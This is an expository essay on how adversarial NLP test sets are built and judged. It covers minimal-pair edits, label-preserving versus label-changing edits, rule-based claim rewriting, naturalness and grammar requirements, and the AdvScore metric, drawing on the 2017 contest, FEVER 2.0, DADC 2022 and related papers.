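The UD English result shows what pairs can find. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase describes the talks, while in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The model analyzed every sentence correctly in only 17.3% of the sets, and the paper concluded that it mostly followed a fixed preference for one reading, whatever the phrase contained.

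The edited examples might have been harder or worse written than the originals. To check, the researchers answered at least 100 originals and their edited versions for each of four datasets, leaving out items they had written themselves. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb and 1.2 on a dataset of arguments, but by 6.8 on one of the two reading-comprehension sets. Some of the model's 15.1-point drop on that dataset may therefore be due to harder or worse-written questions.

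Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples needed between 17 and 50 hours. The sentences for grammatical analysis took about 15 minutes each. Experts also labelled some edits by type, which lets a developer see which types of edit cause the most failures. On DROP, for instance, the model scored 47.3 when the edit changed the order of events and 67.5 when it added a step of reasoning. The authors stressed that failing a contrast set reveals a problem, but passing one proves little, since nobody can write every nearby input.

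Some of these edits were not small. In the published IMDb example, a negative review says the premise is promising but the film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience. The positive version changes the premise to "perfect" and the gags to "hilarious", and also rewrites the opening and ending. Reviewers spread their opinion over several clauses, so changing one word often isn't enough to reverse it.

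### How far two editors agree on a minimal edit

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) describes a project to improve training data. Crowd workers revised film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The researchers asked them to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes, reasoning that such edits would show which parts of the text determine the label. Workers spent about five minutes on each review and earned $0.65. The researchers checked every revision and rejected about 2%.

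They gave each review to two workers and measured the overlap between their edits by dividing the number of places both had changed by the number that either had changed. The overlap was 25.5% overall, 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words or punctuation marks, and 16.2% for the longest ones. So two people following the same instruction mostly changed different parts of the text. This doesn't measure the size of the edits, but it suggests that a review usually has many acceptable minimal edits. A contest can reasonably require a breaker's edit to be small and clear, but not to be the smallest one possible.

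The revised reviews exposed a weakness in a neural network trained only on the original reviews. It classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly but 55.7% of the revised ones. When trained on both kinds, it scored 81.7% and 92.0%, respectively.

Later researchers questioned whether minimal edits make the best training data. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that a text can have several features that justify its label, and workers who rely on simple patterns may change only a few of them. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, allowed a language model to make larger edits and found that the edited texts sometimes trained a sentiment classifier better than human revisions did. This objection matters less in a contest, because the builder can still tell what went wrong from a narrow edit, even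 if it may teach a model little.

### Pairs of translations

The 2017 contest also inspired a task for metrics, which are programs that score translations, often by comparing them with a human translation called the reference. In 2022 WMT, a yearly machine-translation conference, asked breakers for sentences that would fool metrics. Its *Challenge Sets Subtask* required a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. The example is a German sentence about shampoo and "Schuppen". The good translation says that the shampoo helps against dandruff, and the incorrect one says that it helps against flakes.

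A metric passes if it gives the good translation the higher score. The organisers counted how often this happened across a breaker's examples. The metric makes one comparison per pair, so it can't get both halves wrong, and the awkward last row of the 2017 table no longer applies. The breaker also names the phenomenon each pair tests.

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) contains 36,476 examples covering 68 phenomena and 146 language pairs. One set tests whether metrics use the source sentence at all. In one example, the German source says that the manager fired "die Bäckerin", a female baker, while the English reference says "the baker". The two candidates say "the female baker" and "the male baker". Each adds one word to the reference, and only the German source shows which is correct. If a metric often scores the wrong candidate higher, it probably makes too little use of the source.

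The authors could have made every pair by inserting an error into a copy of the reference, but they considered this unrealistic because it would test metrics only on translations with a single error. In many of their pairs, the good translation has its own faults and is merely better than the other. This creates the same difficulty as the long rewrites of 2017, since a metric may score the worse translation higher because of a fault unrelated to the phenomenon being tested.

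Their examples of missing text largely avoid this. A program removed a phrase from the source sentence, and one translation system translated both versions. The authors kept a pair only if deleting words from the longer translation produced the shorter one. The two translations therefore differ only in the missing words, and any other mistakes in the shorter one also appear in the longer one. *ACES* (2023) reports that the team entered the whole collection again the following year.

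## Edits that keep the label and edits that change it

A breaker who edits a sentence also states what its answer should be. The breaker claims that the answer stays the same after a label-preserving edit, such as the "mad for this movie" edit, and becomes a different one after a label-changing edit, such as replacing "horrible" with "wonderful".

An edit can keep the label and still change the meaning. "Emotional pain" and "emotional power" mean different things, but the Utrecht team judged both versions of that review to be praise. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how language models perform on altered prompts, uses a definition that fits this case, treating an edit as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the edit removes nothing needed to find it.

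The 2017 sentiment task had only two correct labels, so the one-right, one-wrong rule depended on whether the system gave the same answer to both inputs.

| Edit | System gives the same answer twice | System gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Label-preserving | no break | break |
| Label-changing | break | no break |

The table leaves out systems that answered "neutral". For the rest, a label-preserving pair catches a system that changes its answer when it shouldn't, and a label-changing pair catches one that doesn't change its answer when it should. A system can avoid one fault because it has the other. For example, if a system called every review positive, every label-changing pair would catch it, but no label-preserving pair would.

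### Invariance and directional tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method for testing NLP systems that uses both kinds of edit. It has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels. An invariance test makes edits that keep the label, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the prediction in a known way.

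Unlike a label-changing pair, a directional test doesn't require the edit to change the label. After adding "You are lame." to a tweet, the tester expects only that the sentiment will not become more positive, and counts a failure if the score rises by more than 0.1. A tweet that was already negative can keep the same score and pass. The tester can also specify a new label. If two questions both ask for the population of England and the tester changes "England" to "Turkey" in one of them, the questions are no longer duplicates.

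Invariance and directional tests don't need a gold label for the original input, because the tester only compares the system's two predictions. Testers can therefore easily run thousands of them on unlabelled tweets. But a system can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong prediction for both inputs, just as it could escape a break in 2017 by getting both inputs wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services in late 2019. Google's changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases when only a location changed, and Amazon's did so in 24.8% of cases after the testers added a random web address or username, though neither edit should affect sentiment. Google's service also gave a higher score in 34.6% of cases after the testers added a clearly negative phrase.

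More recent models still have both faults. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) describes adding made-up words to benchmark questions. Average accuracy usually barely changed because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, but a measure of instability on individual questions reached 13.6%. Comparing only the averages would have missed this over-reaction.

To test whether models notice edits that change the task, Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, had six models solve 50 programming problems after edits such as swapping "max" for "min". They ran the resulting programs on the tests for the original problem, which a program written for the edited problem should fail. Only 54% failed. The models probably noticed the edits even less often than that, because some programs will have failed through ordinary mistakes, and the models could not solve 8–15% of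 the unedited problems. Hiding the function's descriptive name made the models more likely to abandon the original solution, so they had apparently been relying on the name to recognise a familiar problem.

### Why breakers wrote so few label-preserving pairs

Only 12 of the Ohio State team's 99 pairs kept the sentiment label. According to Mahler and colleagues, 72 pairs broke more than half of the six systems, and all 72 changed the label. They make up about 83% of the 87 label-changing pairs. Of the four pairs that broke no system, three kept the label.

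The team explained that the edited sentences still contained enough words with the original sentiment. In one pair, the edit kept a complaint that a film wants "so desperately" to be *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, so a system could get both sentences right by noticing those words. The team concluded that it should have left such pairs out, because a correct answer didn't show whether the system had analysed the sentence or only spotted a keyword.

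The minimal-pair requirement makes this more likely. If an edit changes only one or two words, a system that mostly adds up the sentiment of words will tend to give both sentences the same answer, which must be wrong for one of them if the edit changed the label. A label-preserving edit usually has to introduce a misleading word, such as "mad" or "pain", to cause a break. Of the seven pairs that Ettinger and colleagues published, the two label-preserving pairs produced 4 breaks out of a possible 12, and the five label-changing pairs produced 21 out of 30. The organisers chose those pairs because they were interesting, but the difference is in the same direction as Ohio State's.

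A breaker's score depended on the share of its pairs that broke systems, so every pair that failed to break one lowered it. A team that wanted to win therefore had good reason to drop label-preserving edits, whatever they might have revealed. It also had little reason to write edits that made a sentence easier. Such edits could earn breaks too, but Mahler and colleagues wrote almost none.

The resulting test set barely tests for over-reaction. On Ohio State's 99 pairs, a system that called everything positive would break 87 times, while an equally useless system that reversed its answer after every edit would break only 12 times. CheckList reports a separate failure rate for each test, so a tester can see both faults. A contest could also expose both by scoring label-keeping and label-changing pairs separately, or by requiring a minimum number of each.

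### Pairs whose label is open to doubt

The Utrecht team, Staliūnaitė and Bonfil (2017), won the 2017 contest among the breakers and explained how they chose their labels in *Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*. For each comment, they asked whether it would persuade them to watch the film and whether it would probably come with a five-star rating. They warned that other people might judge differently. They thought adding a neutral label would not have solved this, because some sentences have several plausible readings, and a sentence that could be read as either praise or criticism isn't neutral.

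The two questions can also have different answers. The team rewrote one review to say that "horrible dialogue and abysmal acting" make the film funnier than you might expect. Some people would watch that film, but few would give it five stars.

A doubtful label matters a great deal in a pair, because reversing the label of one sentence turns a label-changing pair into a label-preserving one. If the systems answered only "positive" or "negative", every break in the table above then becomes a non-break, and vice versa.

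The Ohio State team took the sentence "This quirky, snarky contemporary fairy tale could have been a family blockbuster", which it labelled negative, and changed "could" to "should" to make it positive. Five of the six systems got the edited sentence wrong. The negative label for "could have been" is fairly safe, and Staliūnaitė and Bonfil labelled a similar sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* the same way. But "should have been" has two readings. The film may have deserved a bigger audience, which is praise, or it may have wasted its advantages, which is criticism. The Utrecht questions don't help here, because a reader has to choose a reading before answering them. A judge who chose the second reading would say that the five systems were right.

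In another Ohio State pair, "This is one of the worst movies of the year" became "This is not one of the worst movies of the year" and kept its negative label. The pair broke no system. Ribeiro and colleagues, by contrast, expected sentences like "The food is not poor." to be positive or neutral. In a review, though, "not one of the worst" sounds like faint praise and would be unlikely to accompany a five-star rating. If the edited sentence had been labeled positive, the same answers would have counted as a break for every system that answers only positive or negative.

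The team was also inconsistent about word order. In one pair it swapped the halves of a sentence around "but" and reversed the label, reasoning that the half after "but" often decides the sentiment. In another it changed "Big on slogans, but low on personality" to "Low on personality, but big on slogans" and left the label negative. The negative label is defensible because "big on slogans" is not much of a compliment, but a reader who applied the rule from the first pair and took the slogans as a strength would label the sentence positive.

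Mahler and colleagues deleted "sweet" from "I think it's a sweet film" and labelled the result, "I think it's a film", negative. They relied on the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers normally give as much information as the listener needs. If the best a reviewer can say is that it's a film, the reviewer probably didn't like it. They admitted that the sentence contains nothing overtly negative. Five of the six systems failed to label it negative, but many readers would call it neutral.

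The Utrecht team's "Ridiculous, confusing, vaguely noir-ish nonsense. A+" looks stranger, but its label is safer. The grade alone is almost enough to answer the five-star question. A reader could still take the grade as sarcasm, as the Ohio State team expected readers to take "terrific" in quotation marks. All the systems got the sentence wrong, and Staliūnaitė and Bonfil suspected that the builders' software had filtered out characters like these before the systems saw them. If so, the systems judged a different sentence, which really is negative.

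### Fixing the label before the sentence exists

For Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues assigned each crowd worker a context and a target label, and asked for a hypothesis to match. To make the task easier to understand, they described the three labels as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither. The worker kept the same context and target through every attempt, and saw the probability the model gave to each label.

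The writer had no original hypothesis to edit, so made no claim about whether an edit kept or changed the label. Because the target label is fixed before the writer sees the model's answer, the writer can't submit something vague, see the model answer "neutral", and then declare that the right answer was entailment. The organisers can also decide how many examples of each label to ask for, which the 2017 rules left to the breakers.

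A target is the label the writer was trying to produce, and the writer may not have succeeded. One worker with the target "contradiction" saw a passage that defined melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons, and wrote that melee weapons are "good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The model answered entailment. Two of the three people who checked the example agreed with the target, and one chose neutral, perhaps because the passage defined what melee weapons are for without ruling out other uses. Checkers could also overrule the target.

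*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tried to automate that check, using reviews that crowd workers had edited to change the sentiment about food or service. The researchers deliberately included many failed edits. In 89 of the 529 pairs, most human readers judged that the intended label had not changed. The researchers kept only the pairs that two automatic judges both approved, which removed 84% of the failed edits and raised the share of correct pairs from 83% to 94%, but also removed half of the good edits. A researcher with plenty of data can accept that loss, but a contest that used this filter would refuse half of the breakers' correctly labelled work.

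### Rewriting factual claims by rule

Thorne and colleagues handwrote 61 rules for rewriting claims, based on common patterns in the FEVER training claims, and used them against fact-checking systems. Of these rules, 19 should keep the label and 42 should turn "supported" into "refuted" or the reverse.

| Kind of rule | Number | Original claim | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the label | 19 | X was directed by Y | Y is the director of X |
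| Simple negation | 19 | X was born in Y | X was never born |
| Complex negation | 23 | X was directed by Y | There is a movie called X which wasn't directed by Y |

The rules rewrite a claim according to its form, regardless of its meaning. One rule changes "X is a Y" to "There is a Y called X", which works when X is a name. Applied to "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini", it produced "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer". The edit was meant to keep the label the same, but nobody is called "Chinatown's producer".

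The rule that produces "X was never born" has a less obvious problem, which is that it is safe only for true claims because it denies the birth and not just the place. If X was born in London, the rule turns the true claim "X was born in London" into a false one, as intended. But the claim "X was born in Paris" is refuted, so its negation should be supported, and "X was never born" is also false.

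Still, about nine in ten of the rules' claims passed a manual check, far more than those from the automatic methods in the same study. The automatic edits were supposed to preserve the label but sometimes changed it by accident. One method, which searches for replacements that change a model's answer without changing the meaning, often swapped "a" for "the" or deleted "only", which can alter whether a claim is true. A paraphrasing program sometimes chose a synonym for the wrong sense of a word.

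The negating rules reduced accuracy more than the label-preserving rules did in every system except Enhanced ESIM. Thorne and colleagues suggested that the systems relied on word overlap between the claim and the evidence. "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" shares nearly all its words with the claim it denies, so a system that mostly compares words will miss the "not". The Ohio State pairs exploited the same weakness.

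Software engineers call these tests metamorphic because they check how the output changes when the input does. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 such tests on three language models, using 36 kinds of edit. The models failed 18% on average, but some failures were false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that the most common cause of false alarms was a mistake in the edit. A program can reverse the sign of a number exactly, but to replace keywords with unrelated terms, it must decide which words are keywords and which terms are unrelated, and it can get either wrong.

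### Checking that a rewritten claim is still the same claim

Language models can rewrite a claim much more freely than rules can, which makes it harder to tell whether the label still holds. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on false claims. The attacker must rewrite a refuted claim while keeping its false content, and succeeds if the fact-checking model (the verifier) stops answering "refuted". The attacker can break this requirement, even by accident, by making the claim true. One test claim is "Danger UXB is a desk", and the evidence describes *Danger UXB* as a British television series. GPT-4.1 rewrote the claim as "Danger UXB is a television series". The verifier no longer refuted it, so the usual measure counts the rewrite as a successful attack, although the verifier was right.

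AtomEval splits the original claim into small statements called atoms, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect its truth, such as dates or negations. A separate language-inference model then checks whether the rewrite still entails each atom, and further rules compare details such as dates and quantities. The valid success rate is

(1/N) Σ [V(C′, E) ≠ refuted] × H(C, C′)

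Here N is the number of claims that the verifier originally got right, C is a claim, C′ is its rewrite, E is the evidence and V is the verifier's answer. The bracket equals 1 if the verifier no longer answers "refuted" and 0 otherwise. H is 1 only if the rewrite keeps every atom of the original claim. The usual success rate uses the same formula without H.

The check requires the rewrite to entail the original but not the reverse, so the rewrite can add new material. This preserves the label of a false claim, because any statement that entails something false is also false. "Danger UXB is a desk that was once used in a British government office" is false, like the original, whether or not the detail about the office is true. The same check wouldn't work for true claims, because adding a false detail would make the whole claim false.

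In one study, GPT-4.1 and the smaller Mistral-7B each rewrote 400 refuted FEVER claims using five strategies, and the resulting 4,000 rewrites were tested on two verifiers. The gap between claims a verifier stopped refuting and valid successes was largest when Mistral-7B removed or weakened details in the claims. One verifier stopped refuting 78.40% of those claims, but only 0.27% (1 of 375) counted as valid successes.

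The paper's counts for both verifiers add up to 2,644 apparent successes, of which 642 (24%) were valid. The validity check also changes which attacker looks stronger. Mistral-7B had more apparent successes than GPT-4.1 (1,869 to 775) but fewer valid ones (264 to 378).

A sentence-similarity filter would not have caught most of this. When GPT-4.1 tried to remove details, again on the verifier with 375 claims, its apparent success rate was 41.07%. Keeping only rewrites that scored close to the original on a standard similarity measure lowered that rate to 40.27%, while the valid rate was 2.13%. Dropping a date or a "not" barely changes a sentence's similarity score but can reverse its label.

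Cen and colleagues found that the check agreed with human labels on 87.5% of 400 rewrites. Most of its mistakes favoured the attacker. The human annotators considered 40 of the 210 rewrites it passed to be invalid. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 repair 40 rewrites that had fooled a verifier but failed the check. All 40 repaired versions passed the check, but only 9 still fooled the verifier. The other 31 attacks had apparently depended on changing the claim, although the repairs may also have removed wording that confused the verifier.

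The check is stricter than a contest needs in one respect. It rejects "Danger UXB is a piece of furniture" because being furniture doesn't entail being a desk. But the new claim is also false, so a contest that required only a correct label would accept it, and a verifier that answered "supported" would be wrong.

The check may also be too lenient in another respect. The paper's main example of a valid attack starts from the false claim that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010, when the evidence gives 2007. GPT-4.1 rewrote the claim to say that "insider reports have indicated" the film was made in 2010. The Ohio State team used nearly the same device in 2017, when it put "Many have told me this is" in front of a compliment to weaken the writer's commitment to it. A claim about what reports have indicated can be true even if the reports are wrong, so a careful judge could decide that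 the evidence no longer refutes the rewritten claim.

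## Naturalness, grammar and whether people can answer

An input can have a correct label and still be an unfair test. Contest organisers have also asked for inputs that are grammatical, that a person might write, that fall within the task, and that a competent person can answer. They often haven't separated these four requirements.

An input can meet some of these demands and fail others. A FEVER 2.0 team submitted the claim "Since 1960, no person was executed for his crime in Republic of Ireland". It needs a "the" before "Republic", but readers can understand it and check it. The question "What is the third word in the passage?" is grammatical and easy, but it tests counting more than reading. "Who is the director of the movie directing?" is also grammatical, but few people would word a question that way. "Who fed Parker?" is an ordinary question, but nobody can answer it from the sentence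 "Parker was fed".

| Contest | Grammatical | Something a person might write | Within the task | People can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language Edition, 2017 | no check | breakers started from real sentences | the real sentences set the subject and style | for question answering, the answer had to stay in the sentence |
| FEVER 2.0, 2019 | the organisers marked each claim | no separate rule | new claims that met the annotation guidelines | the organisers checked the label |
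| DADC task, 2022 | no rule | no rule | questions about the passage's content, with a span as the answer and not yes or no | one valid answer, no expert knowledge, and an expert validator |

### Starting from real sentences

In 2017, one sentence of each pair came unaltered from a real review, which guaranteed that it was natural. The naturalness of the other sentence depended on how the breaker edited it.

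The teams that generated sentences by machine had to sort them by hand. According to Ettinger and colleagues, a team from the Vilnius company VTeX trained neural networks to reproduce film reviews and then fed them the contest's sentences. Half of the output contained a marker for unknown words, so the team discarded that half. Many other sentences were unchanged. From the roughly 150 that had changed, the team picked 100 with "meaningful changes" to submit. It finished last among the four breakers.

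Human-written inputs can also sound odd. One reviewer wrote that a screenwriter named Ross had taken a risk and "has not quite brought it off". Mahler and colleagues at Ohio State removed the "not", leaving "has quite brought it off", and labelled the result positive. Four of the six systems got it wrong. The team called the sentence "slightly degraded" and said that people often judge it archaic or pretentious, though some team members had come across such sentences in British English. It also needs a spoken stress on "quite", which a reader can't see.

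The builders of those four systems could reasonably have complained that, because "not quite" is a common phrase and "has quite brought it off" is a rare one, a reader might assume the reviewer forgot the "not" and take the sentence as criticism. "Has succeeded in bringing it off" would have been clearer, but it is a larger edit, and the contest asked for small ones.

Mahler and colleagues tried to write sentences that sounded like real reviews but had "no empirical way to check how well we did". They thought that unnatural or out-of-domain sentences would probably break systems more easily, and hoped to find a better safeguard. A simple check would have been to show readers both sentences of a pair and ask which came from a real review. If readers picked the original only about half the time, the edits would have been natural enough.

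### Marking claims for grammar

FEVER 2.0 had no source sentences to rely on, so the organisers read the new claims themselves. Thorne and colleagues counted a claim as correct only if it was grammatical, had the right label and met the annotation guidelines. The share of correct claims ranged from 64.71% to 84.81% among the three qualifying teams.

A single percentage doesn't show which of the three conditions a team's claims failed. Kim and Allan, whose team had the lowest rate, published details for 101 of their claims. The annotators marked 23 of them (22.8%) as ungrammatical. Nine of those also had a wrong label, so 14 claims failed on grammar alone.

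Kim and Allan wrote that the ungrammatical claims were spread evenly over their types of attack, but their own counts don't support this.

| Type of claim | Claims | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of regions, generated from a template | 47 | 8 |
| Facts that Wikipedia describes as unclear, handwritten | 20 | 8 |
| Four other types of attack, handwritten | 22 | 7 |
| Ordinary claims added to balance the labels, handwritten | 12 | 0 |

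The team wrote 42 claims by hand to fool a system, and 15 of them (36%) were ungrammatical. All 12 of the claims it wrote without that aim were grammatical. The samples are small, but the difference suggests that trying to fool the system made the sentences worse, and that carelessness was not the only cause.

Some of these errors probably had nothing to do with why the systems failed. To check the claim about Ireland, a system has to find that the last execution there took place in 1954 and infer that there were none after 1960. Adding "the" wouldn't make that easier. Kim and Allan did not publish the decision on each claim, but the annotators marked three of the five claims of this type as ungrammatical. A strict grammar rule is easy to apply, and breakers can avoid the penalty by having their claims proofread, but the rule excludes some fair tests. The FEVER 2.0 organisers hosted the systems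 themselves, so they could have corrected small slips and run the systems again to check whether the slips had caused the failures.

### Keeping questions within the task

The 2022 DADC Workshop contest had the most detailed rules about scope. Each question needed exactly one valid answer in the passage and could not be a yes-or-no question. It had to be about the passage's content, not its structure, so asking for the third word was not allowed. It could rely on common sense, such as knowing that the sky is blue, but not on expert knowledge.

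Most of these rules protect the builder from failures that nobody could avoid. The model could only return a piece of the passage, so it would have failed on every yes-or-no question, however good it was. For the same reason, the 2017 organisers banned questions whose answer no longer appeared in the sentence.

The 2022 rules contain nothing about grammar or naturalness. Romero Diaz and colleagues reported that their questions became less natural because a continuous piece of text had to answer each one. They found it very hard to fool the model, partly because of this requirement, and often resorted to complicated syntax, including island violations. An island is a part of a sentence from which English speakers don't normally form a question. For example, speakers wouldn't turn "Ann left because she heard the news" into "What did Ann leave because she heard?" Readers can work out what that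 question means, but most would say that it isn't proper English. The FEVER 2.0 organisers would probably have rejected it, but the 2022 rules didn't exclude it.

The team concluded that many of its successful questions were unnatural and probably not much use for real applications. It proposed that the platform give each question a "naturality score" to encourage questions that people might really ask. Such a score would have to separate unnatural questions from unusual ones. For example, one of the team's strategies was to ask a question the way a five-year-old would. Few adults would write such a question, but a child might, so a system that fails on it has failed on input it could easily receive.

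### The dispute over garden-path questions

A garden-path sentence leads the reader to an interpretation that turns out to be wrong. Someone reading "Who is the director of the movie directing?" thinks the question is about who the director is, until the last word shows that it is about whom the director is directing.

Kovatchev and colleagues, the winners in 2022, used such questions in their official entry. One was about a passage that mentions Holly, Valens, Richardson and Dion. Until the last word, it seems to ask whom Holly approached along with Valens and Richardson, which would make the answer Dion. The last word shows that the question is who called that person, so the right answer is Holly. The model answered "Dion". The published rules allow the question because it is grammatical, is about the passage's content and has a single span as its answer.

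The objection to counting a failure like this against a system is that it shows very little about how the system would do in use, because people rarely ask such questions. Romero Diaz and colleagues raised this concern, and Mahler and colleagues raised a similar one. Kovatchev and colleagues conceded part of the point. They wrote that people normally cooperate when they talk and avoid difficult constructions, and that their own successful attacks all did the opposite.

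They still considered the questions fair, because people can understand surprising sentences as well as typical ones, so a system that is supposed to answer whatever a person could answer should handle them too. They added that some questions seem odd only because the writer has the passage at hand. One of their questions asked where the Opry was on June 13, 1935, when the passage said only that it moved to one theatre in 1934 and to another in 1936. Nobody looking at the passage would ask that, but someone might well ask an automated assistant. This argument is a good defence of the Opry question but a weaker one of the garden-path question, whose wording is odd whoever asks it.

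Ettinger and colleagues gave a different reason in 2017. They expected any released system to be "adversarially tested by users who want to break it for fun", which would make strange inputs part of normal use. This argument shows that systems will receive such inputs, but not how often, or whether the failures matter. It also justifies a wider range of inputs than the organisers allowed. Users who want to break a system for fun won't keep to film reviews or good grammar, but the 2017 breakers had to start from film reviews.

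Much of the disagreement goes away once the purpose of the test is clear. Garden-path questions are good for finding out whether a system can analyse a sentence to the end, but they would distort an estimate of how often it will fail its users, which requires inputs like those that users write. In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman similarly rejected adversarially collected sets as benchmarks, for reasons that apply to natural questions as well, but thought them promising for analysing a model's behaviour.

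People have to be able to answer the question. Kovatchev and colleagues believed that their hardest questions would take readers extra time but that readers would eventually get them right. They collected no human data to test this. If half of all readers also answered "Dion", the model would be making a common human mistake, which is a much less interesting finding.

### Trying the inputs on people

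*Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) did collect human data, using Quizbowl, a competition for school and university teams. Players hear a paragraph of clues that go from hard to easy, and interrupt as soon as they know the answer. For the study, 115 authors from the Quizbowl community wrote 1,213 questions. As they typed, an interface showed them the system's guesses and highlighted the words that had influenced those guesses.

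In the paper's worked example, a question writer starts a question about Brahms by naming Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the system immediately answers correctly. When the writer instead describes Pohl as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, the system wrongly answers Chopin. A human expert has little trouble with either wording.

Choosing writers who knew the format met some of the demands in advance. The format calls for well-edited sentences and a very easy clue at the end, so the writers shared an idea of a question that is hard but fair. To check the result, the researchers mixed 60 of the new questions with 60 from a national high school championship and read them to intermediate and expert players.

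| | Adversarial questions | Championship questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 89.7% | 84.2% |
| Share of the question still unread when players answered | 41.6% | 28.3% |

The difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.16), but the difference in timing is unlikely to be (p = 0.0047). The adversarial questions were therefore no harder for people, and perhaps easier. Length may explain part of the timing gap. The adversarial questions averaged 107 words and the regular ones 134, so players probably reached the easy clue at the end of an adversarial question with a larger share of the question left.

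The same wording made the systems much less accurate. One neural network, which the question writers had never seen in the interface, answered 54.1% of the regular questions correctly but 32.4% of the first round of adversarial ones. The best Quizbowl system of the time had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on regular questions, but in a live match on 40 adversarial questions, a comparable team beat it 300–30. In a second live event, seven human teams played against computers on more than 400 questions and won every match.

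This comparison is more informative than asking whether people find an input natural. If the edits had made the questions vague or badly written, the players' scores should have fallen along with the systems'. But the players were experts, and most people would fail many of these questions. The criterion "a competent person can answer" is therefore vague until the organisers specify who counts as competent. The 2022 rules set the standard at "a sufficiently well-trained human" and excluded expert knowledge, so they would not have allowed most Quizbowl questions.

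### Requiring every judge to be certain

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a stricter test for an image classification contest. Builders submit a program that sorts pictures into birds and bicycles, and attackers may send it any picture. An attack succeeds if the program confidently gives the wrong answer and every human judge agrees on the right one. The program may decline to answer when its confidence is low, but it must classify at least 80% of ordinary pictures in a test set correctly.

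At least three judges look at each picture. They can answer "definitely yes", "definitely no" or one of two unsure options, and should choose "definitely" only if they are confident that no other judge will give the opposite answer. If any judge is unsure, the picture is rejected. The bird or bicycle must also be fully visible and fill at least half of the picture. A builder who finds an accepted picture ambiguous can appeal to a review board.

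The proposal requires agreement among people instead of naturalness. The picture need not be one that somebody might plausibly take, and even a photorealistic computer image is acceptable. Applied to language, the rule would allow garden-path questions if all the judges worked them out, and it would probably exclude "has quite brought it off".

A rule of this kind also rejects many fair inputs. Suppose that 90% of readers find a sentence clear and that the judges decide independently. All three will accept it 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the rule rejects more than a quarter of such sentences. A sentence that only half of readers find clear still gets through 12.5% of the time. Rejecting fair inputs does little harm in the image contest, because an attacker can upload a similar picture. Brown and colleagues also chose birds and bicycles because people can reliably tell them apart.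 Few language tasks are that clear-cut, and a unanimity rule would remove many of the inputs closest to the line between two labels.

### AdvScore

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, turned the comparison between people and models into a number, AdvScore. It rests on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Here the test-takers include both people and models. The chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

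p = σ(γ(β − θ))

where β is the test-taker's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The number γ describes how strongly success depends on skill. If γ is large, test-takers above the question's level nearly always succeed and those below it nearly always fail. If γ is 0, skill makes no difference.

The score of a question is

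AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

- μ is the margin: the predicted success of skilled people minus that of skilled models. "Skilled" means above the average of one's own group.
- δ is meant to measure ambiguity. It is the average deviation in predicted success among the best people, those at least one standard deviation above the human average.
- κ rewards questions that separate strong test-takers from weak ones. Its definition involves an integral over all skill levels, which works out to γ, so κ = 1 − e^(−γ).

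A positive score means people do better than models, and a dataset's score is the average over its questions. Sung and colleagues collected a new dataset, AdvQA, and compared it with three older ones. TrickMe is the set of Quizbowl questions by Wallace and colleagues, FM2 contains claims to check, and Bamboogle has two-step questions such as "Who was the father of the father of psychoanalysis?"

| Dataset | AdvScore | μ | δ | κ |
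|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

The models in this comparison date from 2020 to 2024. With only the 2020 model, TrickMe had the highest score of the four datasets, but its score fell sharply as newer models came in. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. The questions and the people's answers stayed the same, so the scores fell because the models improved.

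The scores also depend on who took the test. Eight teams of trivia experts and some crowd workers answered AdvQA's questions, while Bamboogle's human answers came only from crowd workers. One Bamboogle crowd worker answered "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film. Bamboogle's margin might have been less negative if trivia experts had answered its questions.

The ambiguity penalty can have little effect on a question's AdvScore. One AdvQA question asks for the color of the sky in Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*. The expected answer is orange, but the painting has several hues and the question doesn't specify which part of the sky. People got it right 66.7% of the time and models 8.3%, yet its AdvScore is only 0.188. Sung and colleagues attributed this to its high δ of 0.106, but dividing by 1.106 lowers a score by less than 10%. The published figures imply that the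 margin in the formula was about 0.11, far below the raw gap of 0.58, so most of the reduction came from the fitted probabilities rather than the penalty.

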